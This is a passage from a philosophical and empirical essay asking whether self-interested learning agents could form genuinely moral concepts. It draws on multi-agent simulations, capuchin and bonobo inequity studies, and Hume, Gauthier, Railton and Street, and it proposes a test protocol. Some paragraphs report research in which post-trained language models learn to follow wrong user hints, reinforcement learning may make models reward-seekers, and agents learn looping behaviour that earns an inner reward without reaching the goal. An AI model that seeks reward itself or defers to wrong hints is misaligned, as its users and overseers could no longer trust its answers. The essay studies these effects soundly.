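Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. They also describe two mechanisms they had not programmed. When food was scarce, selfish agents recognised each other as competitors and attacked each other first. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged potential allies, while universal agents didn't need to judge because they helped everyone. These are interesting suggestions, but the numbers are small, and when food was plentiful, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones.

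The simulation can't show whether agents would form moral concepts unaided, because the agents had them from the start. Each agent's instructions gave it a moral type, and before acting it checked whether its plan fit that type. The template for recording a hunt in memory included an entry for judging the hunt's fairness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual behaviour follows the instructions and that only how each type fares in the population is emergent. They also made hunting difficult to encourage collaboration.

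Even with all of this removed, the model would still have been trained on human text. A selfish agent that attacks its rival may be reasoning about competition, but it may also be doing what selfish characters do in stories. The researchers' robustness checks don't address this, because the two other language models they tested also learned from human writing, and rewording the instructions doesn't change a model's training data. Another language model, GPT-5, inferred the agents' types from their behaviour with 89 percent accuracy, so the agents acted in character as judged by a system that learned the same vocabulary.

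### The monkeys and the grape

Research on animals avoids human text, but researchers have long disputed whether animals' behaviour shows a sense of fairness. The dispute began with Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal's *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), in which two capuchin monkeys sat side by side and exchanged tokens with an experimenter for food. When both got cucumber, they usually cooperated. When one got a grape for its token, the other often refused to hand over its own token or rejected the cucumber. According to Science News' *Unfair Trade*, the protests were clearest when the neighbour got the grape without doing anything for it.

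The monkeys may have objected to unequal treatment, but they could also have been disappointed at getting cucumber when they could see a grape. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* that the monkeys in the 2003 experiment also refused more often when the experimenter put the grape in an empty room next door.

Refusing is also an odd way to object to inequality in this experiment. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, notes that a refusal in the ultimatum game also costs the proposer, whereas an animal that refuses its food usually has no effect on what its partner gets. Suppose cucumber is worth c and a grape is worth g. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, an animal that dislikes being behind values the two options at

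- c − α(g − c) if it accepts the cucumber
- −αg if it refuses.

Accepting is better by c(1 + α), however strong the aversion, so a dislike of unequal outcomes alone can't explain the refusals. The monkey would have to be protesting or have some other reason to refuse.

The latest meta-analysis supports the rival explanation. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) uses the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. It compares how often animals refused under different conditions, allowing the effects to vary between species, studies and individuals. The table converts its estimates into odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

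| Comparison | Odds ratio for refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, compared with all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97–1.72 |
| Better food on display, compared with none | 1.67 | 1.11–2.60 |
| Better food given to a partner, compared with only displayed | 1.00 | 0.68–1.41 |

Seeing better food made animals more likely to refuse, but whether a partner received it made no difference on average. This last comparison, which uses only the 17 studies with suitable conditions, matters most because it separates inequality from disappointment. Ritov and colleagues specified the first comparison before collecting the data and label the other two exploratory.

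Finding no evidence of an effect doesn't rule one out, especially in a single species. For capuchins, the last comparison gives an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.29, so a substantial effect remains possible. Ritov and colleagues also left out all research on dogs, which generally measures refusals differently and has often reported inequity aversion. In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, Brosnan (2023) still holds that some nonhuman species object when a partner does better.

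More recent work on bonobos gives her view some support. Radovanović and colleagues pooled two studies of nine bonobos and found that the odds of exchanging a token were 3.25 times as high when the partner got the same food as when it got something better. They then tested whether the animals were disappointed in the experimenter. In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees had refused more often when a human handed out the food than when a machine did, whether or not they had a partner. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave better food to a partner. That fits inequity aversion, but the bonobos' refusals didn't increase in the same way when a human handed out the food, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Only six bonobos took part in this test, three with the human and three with the machine.

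Even humans refuse unequal offers partly for reasons that don't involve other people. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment in which adults rejected unequal offers more often from a person than from a computer. They still rejected many of the computer's offers, although no human partner would have gained from them.

Artificial agents can be disappointed in a precise sense. In Q-learning, the error term is negative whenever a reward is lower than the agent's estimate. An agent that has learned to associate a visible grape with a large reward will register such an error when it gets cucumber, even if it doesn't represent its partner at all. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a control equivalent to the empty room, in which the larger reward goes to no one. Suppose an agent refuses 10 percent of small rewards when nothing better is visible, 28 percent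 when a larger reward goes to an empty location, and 30 percent when it goes to a partner. The partner accounts for only 2 points of the 20-point increase, but without the empty-location condition, all 20 could look like a strong objection to unfairness.

### Worlds too small to produce the concept

Designers can also cause a false negative. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, let agents evolve without any reward. The agents had to collect water, energy and the biomass they needed to produce offspring. Each inherited a small network from its parent, with random changes. The largest populations exceeded 60,000.

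In one environment, a beach, agents that wandered ashore often died there, so biomass built up on land. Some populations evolved to travel inland, collect it and return to the water. Agents with a compass did this in all four runs at every world size from 256 × 256 cells upwards. They did it less consistently in smaller worlds, where populations were also more likely to die out. Agents without a compass rarely did it at any size.

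The length of a run also mattered. In one run with compasses, the trips began only after about 150,000 steps, when the population had shrunk. Someone who stopped at 100,000 steps would have concluded that the agents couldn't make them. In small worlds, useful behaviours could also emerge and then disappear because of early accidents, as John (2026) explains in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*. Researchers who probe only the final networks could miss a concept that existed earlier.

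But a bigger world would not be enough to make these agents suitable for the proposed test. Their networks had no memory, so they could not record who had returned a favour. Failing to find a reciprocity variable in them would only confirm this limit of the design.

A negative result therefore needs evidence that the experiment could have succeeded. Researchers can get such evidence by training the same kind of network with an explicit reward for equality. If they can't find an inequality variable there, the network is too small, the training too short or the probe too weak. They also need to train enough populations. If a concept forms in a fifth of populations, the chance that it forms in none of *n* independent ones is 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at 14 populations.

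### A protocol for a fair test

A fair version of the test could proceed as follows.

1. **Publish the predictions.** Before training, researchers define each variable by a formula, predict the worlds in which it should appear and set the score that counts as a success. They label any later analysis exploratory, as Ritov and colleagues did.
2. **Draw the worlds at random.** Payoffs, scarcity, group size and the chance of meeting again all vary within a published range. Some worlds offer no benefit from cooperation.
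3. **Make the agents unequal and separate.** They differ in speed and in what they gain from food. Each has its own network with enough memory to keep track of partners, and its reward depends only on what it obtains for itself.
4. **Fix the settings on a solitary task.** The researchers then train at least 14 new populations in each kind of world and report all of them, including those that collapse.
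5. **Train two comparison groups.** Agents in a non-social group live alone in worlds where food disappears at the same places and times as if others were eating it. Agents in another group receive a reward for equality, to show that the methods can detect the variable.
6. **Probe throughout training.** The analysts don't know which group a network comes from. They also probe untrained networks, and test trained agents with larger rewards that go to nobody.
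7. **Change the variable.** If a probe succeeds, the researchers alter what it found and check whether the agents treat their partners differently in worlds they have not seen before.

For the probes, the relevant number is how much social training adds:

social contribution = score after social training − the higher of the untrained and non-social scores

If a probe for inequality scores 0.70 on an untrained network, 0.80 after non-social training and 0.85 after social training, only the last 0.05 can be attributed to interaction with other agents.

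The experiment would need a manageable amount of computing. Fourteen populations in each of ten kinds of world, with one social and two comparison groups, would require 420 training runs. Bejjani and colleagues' largest simulations took about ten hours each on a single high-end processor. At that rate, the experiment would take about 4,200 processor-hours, although reinforcement learning with larger networks would probably need more.

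## Whether a concept learned from self-interest can be a moral one

If researchers ran this protocol and found a reciprocity variable in agents that had only ever pursued their own rewards, a sceptic could accept the result and still deny that the concept was moral. An agent would use the variable to predict who is likely to return a favour and who is likely to hit back. That is prudence, and it would give the agent no reason to consider anyone who could neither help nor harm it in return.

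### Creatures too weak to resent us

David Hume gives the classic statement of the problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. In his theory, justice consists of conventions that people keep because each gains when the others keep them too, and we would gain nothing from such a convention with these creatures.

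*Hume on Resentment* interprets the passage as limiting true society to those who are roughly equal. The weak creatures could obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they would not take part in the conventions that create rights or benefit from them.

A partner that always cooperates is in the same position, because it never retaliates. Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish learner exploited such a partner.

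The weak creatures Hume imagines can hope for gentle treatment from people, because human sympathy doesn't depend on the other party's power. Agents that learn only from their own rewards have no equivalent of sympathy unless training happens to produce one, so the weak can expect worse treatment from them than from Hume's self-interested humans.

### Joyce on the authority of moral judgments

The philosopher Richard Joyce raises a different difficulty in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He argues that when we make a moral judgment, we claim that it has authority over people regardless of what they want or stand to gain. If I tell a traveller that she ought to leave now to catch her train, I will withdraw the advice when she says she doesn't want to catch it. But if I tell a man that he ought not to have beaten his neighbour, I won't withdraw the judgment when he says he enjoyed it and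 expects to get away with it.

He also distinguishes inhibitions from prohibitions. Creatures that never wanted to kill each other would live peacefully, but they might not think of killing as forbidden. By this standard, even perfectly reliable cooperators could lack moral concepts.

A reciprocity variable might fall short of being a moral concept for the same reason. In a selfish agent, a partner's record affects behaviour only by changing the agent's estimate of what each action will earn, so the agent doesn't treat the record as a reason in itself.

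However, Joyce doesn't think that a useful origin stops a judgment from being moral. His own explanation of moral judgments is that they helped our ancestors cooperate. People often give in to a small immediate gain even when cooperation would benefit them more in the long run, and someone who thinks of cheating as forbidden is less likely to give in. Later in the book, Joyce does use this origin against morality. He argues that our ancestors would have come to hold moral beliefs whether or not they were true, so we have no justification for them. But an unjustified moral belief is still a moral belief, because what makes it moral, in his view, is the authority it claims. (He also ties moral judgment closely to language. If he is right about that, a network that never learned to communicate could have at most a precursor of it.)

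### Where a concept came from and what it is about

A concept's origin is what caused the agent to form it, and its content is what it represents. An agent that gathers food forms a variable for walls because bumping into them wastes time, but the variable represents walls, not wasted time. Every variable that training produces in a selfish agent originates in reward, or at least came along with something that does. If this origin made a concept one about self-interest, the agent could not have a concept of a wall.

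*Physics of RL*, a theoretical essay on what reinforcement learning selects for, argues that a system can learn actions that earn high rewards without representing reward. In the extreme case, it memorises a good action for every situation it met in training.

So the prudence objection can't rest on origin alone. It has to be a claim about content, and then it is open to experiment. A variable that researchers have labelled "reciprocity" might represent any of the following:

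- this neighbour can make me pay
- this neighbour returns favours
- this neighbour has been wronged.

An agent could form each of these concepts out of self-interest. The first is prudential, the second describes a neutral fact that a kind agent or a swindler could use, and only the last looks like a moral concept.

Hume's passage bears on content because it concerns whom the concept covers. A variable that doesn't register wrongs against powerless victims isn't a variable for wrongs. Hume's argument explains why a convention among selfish parties would leave out the weak, but it doesn't follow that every concept those parties formed would leave them out too. A concept can apply beyond the cases it was learned from, as when people learn to count using particular things and can then count anything.

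### When self-interest recommends constraint

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends a morality for people who may care nothing for each other. It compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits it most in each situation, including cheating. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even if it could gain by cheating. Gauthier argues that people are translucent, meaning that others can partly tell what they are disposed to do. Constrained maximisers refuse to cooperate with those they recognise as cheats, so straightforward maximisers can lose the benefits of cooperation.

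The prisoner's dilemma used throughout shows when constraint pays, even between strangers who will never meet again. Let *r* be the share of constrained players in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one meets a straightforward player, it is fooled and exploited with probability *q*. In all other cases, both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then

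constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq

and the constrained player does better when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half of the population is constrained, constrained players have to recognise a fellow cooperator at least 2.5 times as often as they fall for a cheat, and more than 6.5 times as often if only a tenth is. Constrained players can therefore do better than unconstrained ones, but only if they are good at telling cooperators from cheats and are not too rare.

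Constrained maximisation is a better answer to Joyce than a threat of retaliation. Two grim-trigger players cooperate because each expects to lose by cheating. A constrained maximiser keeps its side of the bargain even when it expects to gain by cheating, so its commitment has some authority over its immediate interests. The commitment originates in self-interest, but its content isn't "do what benefits me now".

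Gauthier gives no comparable answer to Hume. He accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to contribute, including animals. Trial and error also may not lead to his kind of constraint. An ordinary learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever action was rewarded, so it will learn to cheat at the end of a game if cheating then is rewarded. Constraint would survive training only if partners could detect an agent's disposition before acting, which is another reason to run the proposed test with agents that can partly inspect each other's plans.

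In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber (2013) derive fairness from competition for partners. People who can choose whom to work with will leave a partner who takes too much. Suppose two people produce 10 units together, and either could find a new partner who would split equally, but would lose 1 unit by searching. Neither will then accept less than 4. As the loss from searching shrinks, the division approaches 5 and 5. Someone who contributes more has better offers elsewhere, so the same competition leads to shares in proportion to contribution.

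This explains fair behaviour, but a calculating agent could behave the same way. Baumard and colleagues argue that the most efficient way to earn a good moral reputation may be to be genuinely moral, because calculation is risky. If cheating gains an agent 2 units and exposure would take away 40 through lost partnerships, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 5 percent. An agent that cares about fairness itself avoids the risk of misjudging that chance whenever it could cheat.

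Partner choice also gives the weak some indirect protection. Even if a victim can't retaliate, others may be watching, and they can learn a good deal about a possible partner from how it treats someone it could safely cheat. Hume's creatures would then be safer in public than in private. But if an agent's fairness were genuine in Baumard and colleagues' sense, the agent would also be fair in private, because an agent that checked for witnesses would again be calculating its own interest.

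### How concern could become independent

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello tries to explain how a need for partners became a sense of obligation. On his account, early humans about 400,000 years ago could no longer feed themselves without collaborating, so each had a stake in its partners' welfare, though that concern alone is still strategic. He traces the move from strategy to obligation to the structure of joint work. A hunt has roles, and each role has standards that apply to whoever fills it. Partners who could exchange roles came to see each other as equivalent. They made commitments to each other, accepted that a partner who had been let down was entitled to protest, and began to judge their own conduct by the standards they shared. Later, cultural groups extended such standards to all their members and came to see them as objective.

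Tomasello's account explains why a standard for others' conduct would also apply to one's own, which retaliation does not explain. His evidence comes largely from comparisons of young children and great apes, so the history he proposes is conjecture. But researchers could test his mechanism without humans. In Clean Up, they could train some groups in which each agent is always a cleaner or always a picker, and others in which agents regularly swap roles. If swapping roles matters, an agent's variable for "the cleaner isn't doing its job" should respond to the agent's own idleness mainly in the groups that swap. The account is limited, though, because the standards it explains cover partners and group members and may not protect outsiders.

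The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson give a more general reply in *Unto Others* (1998). They distinguish evolutionary altruism, which concerns a behaviour's effects on reproduction, from psychological altruism, which concerns what an individual ultimately wants. Parental care spreads because it leaves more surviving descendants, but it doesn't follow that parents want descendants or care for a child to make themselves feel better, since they may simply want the child to be well.

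They argue that evolution would often favour this direct concern because it is more reliable. Suppose a parent notices 95 percent of a child's troubles. If it wants the child to be well, it can act on all the troubles it notices. If it only wants to avoid its own distress, it helps only when noticing a trouble also causes distress. If that happens 90 percent of the time, the parent acts on about 86 percent of the child's troubles. The argument is weaker if noticing a trouble always causes distress, because the selfish parent then does equally well and selection favours neither. But it is still enough to show that a selfish origin doesn't imply a selfish motive.

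The distinction also weakens the optimists' case. A process that rewards helping others can produce an individual that helps for selfish reasons, just as a process that rewards self-interest can produce real concern for others. Researchers therefore can't use an agent's reward function to determine what it wants.

### Acting on a reward that has gone

In one experiment, a learner kept helping after the reward for helping had stopped. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) modelled how a child might keep a caregiver's values after the caregiver is gone. They began with a single agent on a small grid. The agent received a small penalty for moving forward, and a caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, because moving now brought only penalties.

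Other agents had an additional network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, its predictions took their place. The agent's total reward was

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i,

where R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the additional network. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when it is absent. These agents kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed. They could even continue learning in grids with more obstacles than they had seen before.

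In a further version, a boulder blocked another player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent only when that player reached its goal. The other player only walked to its goal if it could, so it had no way to repay or punish anyone. After the caregiver left, ordinary agents stopped moving the boulder, but agents with the inner reward kept moving it in grids they had not seen before.

This supports Sober and Wilson's point, because behaviour that an agent first learned for an outside reward later persisted without it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also suggest that a selfish learner might benefit from such a mechanism because planning far ahead is difficult, and valuing the goals that earlier learners found useful is an easier substitute. But the designers built the inner reward and the switch that turned it on, and the caregiver that rewarded helping could just as easily have taught the agent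 to block the other player.

It is also uncertain what the inner reward represents, so a concern that has become independent of its origin may still be for the wrong thing. The reward might represent the other player's success, or just a green shape arriving at a green square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had instead rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal. When they trained the inner reward on a twelfth of the data in the single-agent task, agents learned to move in loops that earned the reward without reaching the square.

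### What training keeps

Whether this could happen without a designer depends on which traits training strengthens. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes the process exactly. Let *s* measure how strongly a piece of behaviour shows some trait, and let ω be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If each piece of behaviour keeps the same score, the average level of the trait changes by

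ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

A trait therefore spreads if it tends to accompany whatever training makes more likely, even if the trait itself earns no reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from a user in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar equation that used measurements taken before reinforcement learning began to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

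According to the equation, which policies spread depends on whether the agents meet any of Hume's creatures. Suppose equal numbers of agents follow each of three policies, and each policy spreads in proportion to its earnings. Exploiters cheat everyone, prudent agents cheat only the helpless, and considerate agents cheat nobody. An agent earns 2 for cheating a neighbour who can retaliate and 4 for cooperating with one. It earns 6 for cheating a helpless neighbour and 4 for sparing one.

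| Neighbours in training | Exploiters earn | Prudent agents earn | Considerate agents earn | Share of considerate agents after one step | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All can retaliate | 2 | 4 | 4 | Rises from 33% to 40% | 50% |
| Half are helpless | 4 | 5 | 4 | Falls from 33% to 31% | 0% |

In the first world, consideration for the helpless arises as a by-product of cooperation. Nothing selects for or against it, because prudent agents never meet a helpless neighbour they could gain by cheating. In the second world, it disappears. An agent from the first world might spare the first helpless neighbour it met and still learn to cheat such neighbours after meeting a few hundred. A researcher who wants to know whether self-interest can support a concern for the weak should therefore include weak agents during training, not only in the final test.

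Variety in training has a similar double effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours traits that are useful in many environments over tricks that work in only one. Its main example is seeking reward itself.

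The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. In each environment, a system can either use a local skill or reason about how to get reward. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to others, so all of them strengthen a general habit of reasoning about reward. In simulations with enough variety, this habit could take over even when it was rare at first, provided it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills. *Physics of RL* describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

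A commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might favor a general concept of harm or reciprocity in the same way. But if an experimenter varies the worlds, partners and payoffs while always rewarding an agent for its own gains, every world has that reward in common. Varied training might therefore produce a more general moral concept, or a more general skill at working out what benefits the agent.

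Evidence from language models is so far mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes systems more reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported such an effect in a study that gave models from different stages of training conflicting accounts of what their grader and other authorities wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A small network in an orchard has no representation of a grader, so the closest equivalent there would be behaviour that depends only on the agent's own value estimate.

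### Marks of a moral variable

These arguments suggest three observable differences between a moral variable and a prudential one.

| Mark | How to test for it | What prudence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| It covers the powerless | Harm a third party that can retaliate, then do the same to one that can't | The variable responds only to the first |
| It persists in private and at the end | Signal that nobody can see the agent and that no further round will come | The agent cheats |
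| It covers the agent's own acts | Train a probe on thefts by others, then use it while the agent steals | The variable registers threats from others and misses the agent's own theft |

Each test can mislead. An agent may respond to harm to a powerless neighbour because it can't tell who is powerless, so the experimenter has to show that it makes the distinction in other tasks. An agent may cooperate in the last round because it has lost count, so the experimenter should check that the signal that the last round has come also stops it from investing in anything else that brings a reward only later, such as planting berries. A probe for theft might respond to the agent's own thefts only because the agent has gained food, so the experimenter should compare that response with the probe's response when the agent picks the same amount from a tree that belongs to nobody.

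Two of the three marks, coverage of the powerless and coverage of one's own acts, test the concept's content. Behaviour in private mainly tests whether the concept moves the agent when self-interest doesn't. An agent could represent its own theft from a helpless neighbour and still keep stealing, in which case its concept would be more than prudential even though it didn't change the agent's behaviour. Joyce would probably ask for more than all three marks, since an agent could pass through strong inhibitions alone. A partial test of the concept's authority would be whether the variable has the same value when the thief badly needs the food as when it has plenty.

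Several experiments already described show behaviour that resembles one of the marks, though each has another explanation.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The boulder game | Agents help a player that can't repay them, after the caregiver has left | The caregiver rewarded helping, and the designers built the inner reward |
| Köster and colleagues' berry world | Agents avoid forbidden berries when alone | The berries harm nobody else, and habit would have the same effect |
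| Baker's randomised preferences | Agents respond to how others treat third parties | Each agent's reward depended partly on the others' rewards |
| Tennant and colleagues' rule-based agents | Agents restrain their own conduct, even when partners exploit them | The rule was the reward |

Köster and colleagues' agents also illustrate why an agent might not apply a concept to itself. They recognised offenders by a mark visible to everyone except the offender, so the cue they used to decide whom to punish could never apply to their own acts. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers affected an agent's reward only when that agent zapped another.

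Evidence from inside the networks suggests that the agents' concepts are prudential. Wichers's agent represented the simulated human's state well only when an angry human would mean fewer apples for the agent. The value estimates of Jiang and colleagues' agents rose with a partner's success only when that success could lead to a reward for the agents themselves. Neither experiment tested how an agent represents harm to a third party.

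Weis and colleagues' agents seem the most likely to have formed a reciprocity variable from ordinary rewards, but they may be among the least likely to show concern for the powerless. Some of the simple partners they trained with would have kept cooperating almost whatever the agents did. Those partners were in the position of Hume's creatures, and exploiting them earned the agents more reward, so the agents had a steady incentive to do so from the start of training.

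## What finding or not finding such concepts would mean for moral naturalism

If the agents in the proposed test formed only prudential concepts, moral naturalism could still be true. Some naturalists think human morality itself grew out of prudence. Naturalism also doesn't imply anything about who will discover moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, philosophers usually take its core claim to be that moral properties are natural properties. Predictions about agents without language therefore depend on which natural properties a particular naturalist has in mind.

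### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) treats goodness as a property rather like health. A healthy person has many features that tend to occur together, either because they help maintain one another or because some underlying process maintains them all, and no single feature makes the person healthy. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster. His main examples are biological species, in which most features are common but not universal. Species have borderline cases but are still real divisions in nature.

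The cluster that defines goodness consists of things that satisfy important human needs and whatever unites those things. Boyd thinks these needs include physical and medical ones, and probably also friendship, joint effort, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art. Mutual respect, democracy and rules of courtesy probably help unite the goods that meet these needs. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what unites them. People discover what belongs in the cluster partly through social experiments. Boyd argues, for instance, that only the experience of early democracies allowed people to see how deeply wrong slavery was.

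A learner that compresses its experience should detect such clusters. If well-fed agents are usually safe and have reliable partners, a single variable for how well an agent is doing will predict a great deal. That variable would resemble one of Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, although their mediation condition would fail wherever one good directly produces another.

However, Boyd's cluster is made up of human goods, and agents that need only apples have no such cluster to discover. Boyd thinks evolution helps explain why people recognise many of their own and others' needs, but simulated agents have no such history. His theory therefore predicts very little about the agents that researchers have trained so far. An experimenter could come closer to the conditions it describes by giving agents several needs, such as food, warmth, and repairs that only a partner can make, and arranging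 the world so that meeting one need makes the others easier to meet. We would then expect the agents to learn a variable for the whole cluster, but it would represent what is good for them rather than for humans.

### Learning by trial and error what is good

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton starts from two conditions any realist has to meet. Moral facts must exist independently of what people think about them, and they must affect people in ways that can correct their thoughts and actions.

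His example of both is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Clear liquids would be good for him, even though he doesn't want any. Facts about his body and circumstances make this true, and they also explain why a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids. He happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better. After enough trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why.

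Railton describes this as largely unreflective experimentation with positive and negative reinforcement, which is close to a description of reinforcement learning. Such experimentation doesn't require language. On his account, agents should often come to want what is good for them, but fail when the feedback is slow or confusing. Köster and colleagues' agents failed in this way. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the slow-acting poison.

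Railton extends this account from what is good for an individual to what is morally right, which he identifies with what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone had complete information. A society that neglects some group's interests tends to produce discontent, even if all its members believe it is just, and that discontent can create pressure for fairer norms. Railton therefore thinks facts about rightness can help explain social change. He compares such explanations to saying that a roof collapsed because its rafters should have been thicker for that much snow.

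This feedback fails in Axtell and colleagues' divided societies, where a light agent that acts alone in claiming more than 30 percent gets nothing from dark agents. Railton allows for such failures, since he says that a neglected group may be too scattered or weak to mobilise, and that plantation slavery lasted for centuries. His account suggests an experiment in which light agents can signal to each other and raise their claims together. The division should then become more equal, whether or not any agent has a concept of equality. Failing to find such a concept inside the networks would therefore be only weak evidence against his theory.

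The theory also does not imply that self-interested agents will protect the powerless. Railton points out that children and future generations cannot mobilise, and that to explain why there is pressure on their behalf, we must explain how people come to include others within their own interests.

### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

The naturalist theory closest to the proposed test is in Sterelny and Fraser's *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2016). They hold that a moral truth is a rule in one of the best available sets of norms for a group. Such a set produces large gains from cooperation and divides them fairly enough that almost everyone has a reason to keep cooperating. Which norms are best depends on the group's size, diversity and way of life.

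They argue that moral beliefs partly track these facts, as ancient astronomy partly tracked the sky. Ancient astronomers were wrong about almost all the general facts, including which bodies orbit which, but people used their lore to navigate and keep calendars. If the relation between day length and the seasons had been different, people would have noticed. Beliefs about witches had no such connection to the world, since persecuting outsiders as alien zombies would have united a community just as well.

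Researchers could apply the same comparison to artificial agents by changing what sustains cooperation and checking whether the agents' variables change with it. They could, for instance, have a group punish a harmless act and ignore one that slowly destroys a shared orchard. A variable that followed only the punishment would be tracking a convention, while one that followed the damage to the orchard would be tracking something Sterelny and Fraser could count as morally relevant.

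Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways people learn such facts. People notice how others react emotionally to what they do, they see how life goes for neighbours with different norms, and groups with better norms tend to do better. Agents that start from random weights have no social emotions to learn from, and they have the other two sources only if the experimenter mixes populations or lets successful groups spread. Sterelny and Fraser should therefore expect these agents to track such facts to some extent, but less well than people do, and expect this tracking to lead to different norms in different environments.

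The blog post *Morality and Evolution 2 Moral Facts* accepts much of this account but asks what makes it an account of *morality*. People treat the wrongness of murder as an end in itself, whereas facts about cooperation concern means to an end. Intelligent reptiles with almost no social life might do worse by cooperating. Sterelny and Fraser agree that, on their view, moral thinking is a version of prudence. They add that evolution has made people's commitment to norms genuine, in that people don't recalculate their interests each time and sometimes keep to a norm even when they lose by it.

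### Selection without moral facts

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, challenges the idea that natural selection could track moral truths at all. She starts from the premise that selection has greatly influenced what people value. A realist must then explain how this influence relates to moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone values.

If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to moral truth, our values could match that truth only by luck, as a drifting boat might happen to reach Bermuda. If the two are related, the realist has to claim that our ancestors left more descendants because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks it is simpler to suppose that moral judgments helped our ancestors reproduce by linking circumstances to responses, whether or not the judgments were true. The judgment that one should return favours linked receiving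 a favour to returning it, just as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling one's hand away.

This describes reinforcement learning almost literally, since training strengthens whichever links between states and actions earn reward. To explain why an agent keeps track of who returns favours, a researcher needs to know the payoffs, the partners and the learning algorithm, but doesn't need to assume that cheating is wrong.

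A naturalist can reply that the explanation does depend on facts about cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used throughout, two grim-trigger players have reason to cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. That threshold is a fact about the game whatever the players believe, and a player that misjudges it can lose points. If moral facts are facts about which arrangements sustain cooperation, they are already part of the explanation, and leaving them out doesn't make it simpler. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) also defends the view that moral attitudes can track moral facts.

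Street anticipates this reply. She accepts that creatures can evolve to track natural facts, but asks what makes certain natural facts the moral ones. If the answer depends on what we value, she no longer counts the view as realist. If it doesn't, the realist again faces the original problem of explaining how selection could have guided us to the right answer.

An experiment with artificial agents would have the same problem. Suppose one population learns to represent the group's total harvest, and another learns to represent the share that goes to its worst-off member. Both quantities are real, and a probe could measure how closely each network tracks them, but nothing in either simulation would settle which quantity, if either, is justice.

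Boyd allows that different communities might use moral words for different properties, each independent of their beliefs. Timothy Williamson has recently given Street a similar answer, which *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses. The community affects only which property its word picks out, as with any word.

Critics find this unsatisfying because of a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. If people otherwise like us used "good" for a different property, we would seem to disagree with them about what is good, not merely to mean different things by the word. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* argues that critics overlook a condition in Boyd's theory, which is roughly that a word refers to something only if its users tend to form true beliefs about it. The proposed test can't help with this dispute, because agents without language have no moral words whose meanings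 could differ.

### Shared problems, shared solutions

Street is sympathetic to antirealism, and her main example of it is a form of constructivism. On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their value judgments would survive being tested against the rest. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare morality on this view to etiquette. If people's attitudes had been different, the facts about etiquette would have been different too. Constructivists can likewise say that the moral facts would have been different if evolution had taken a different course.

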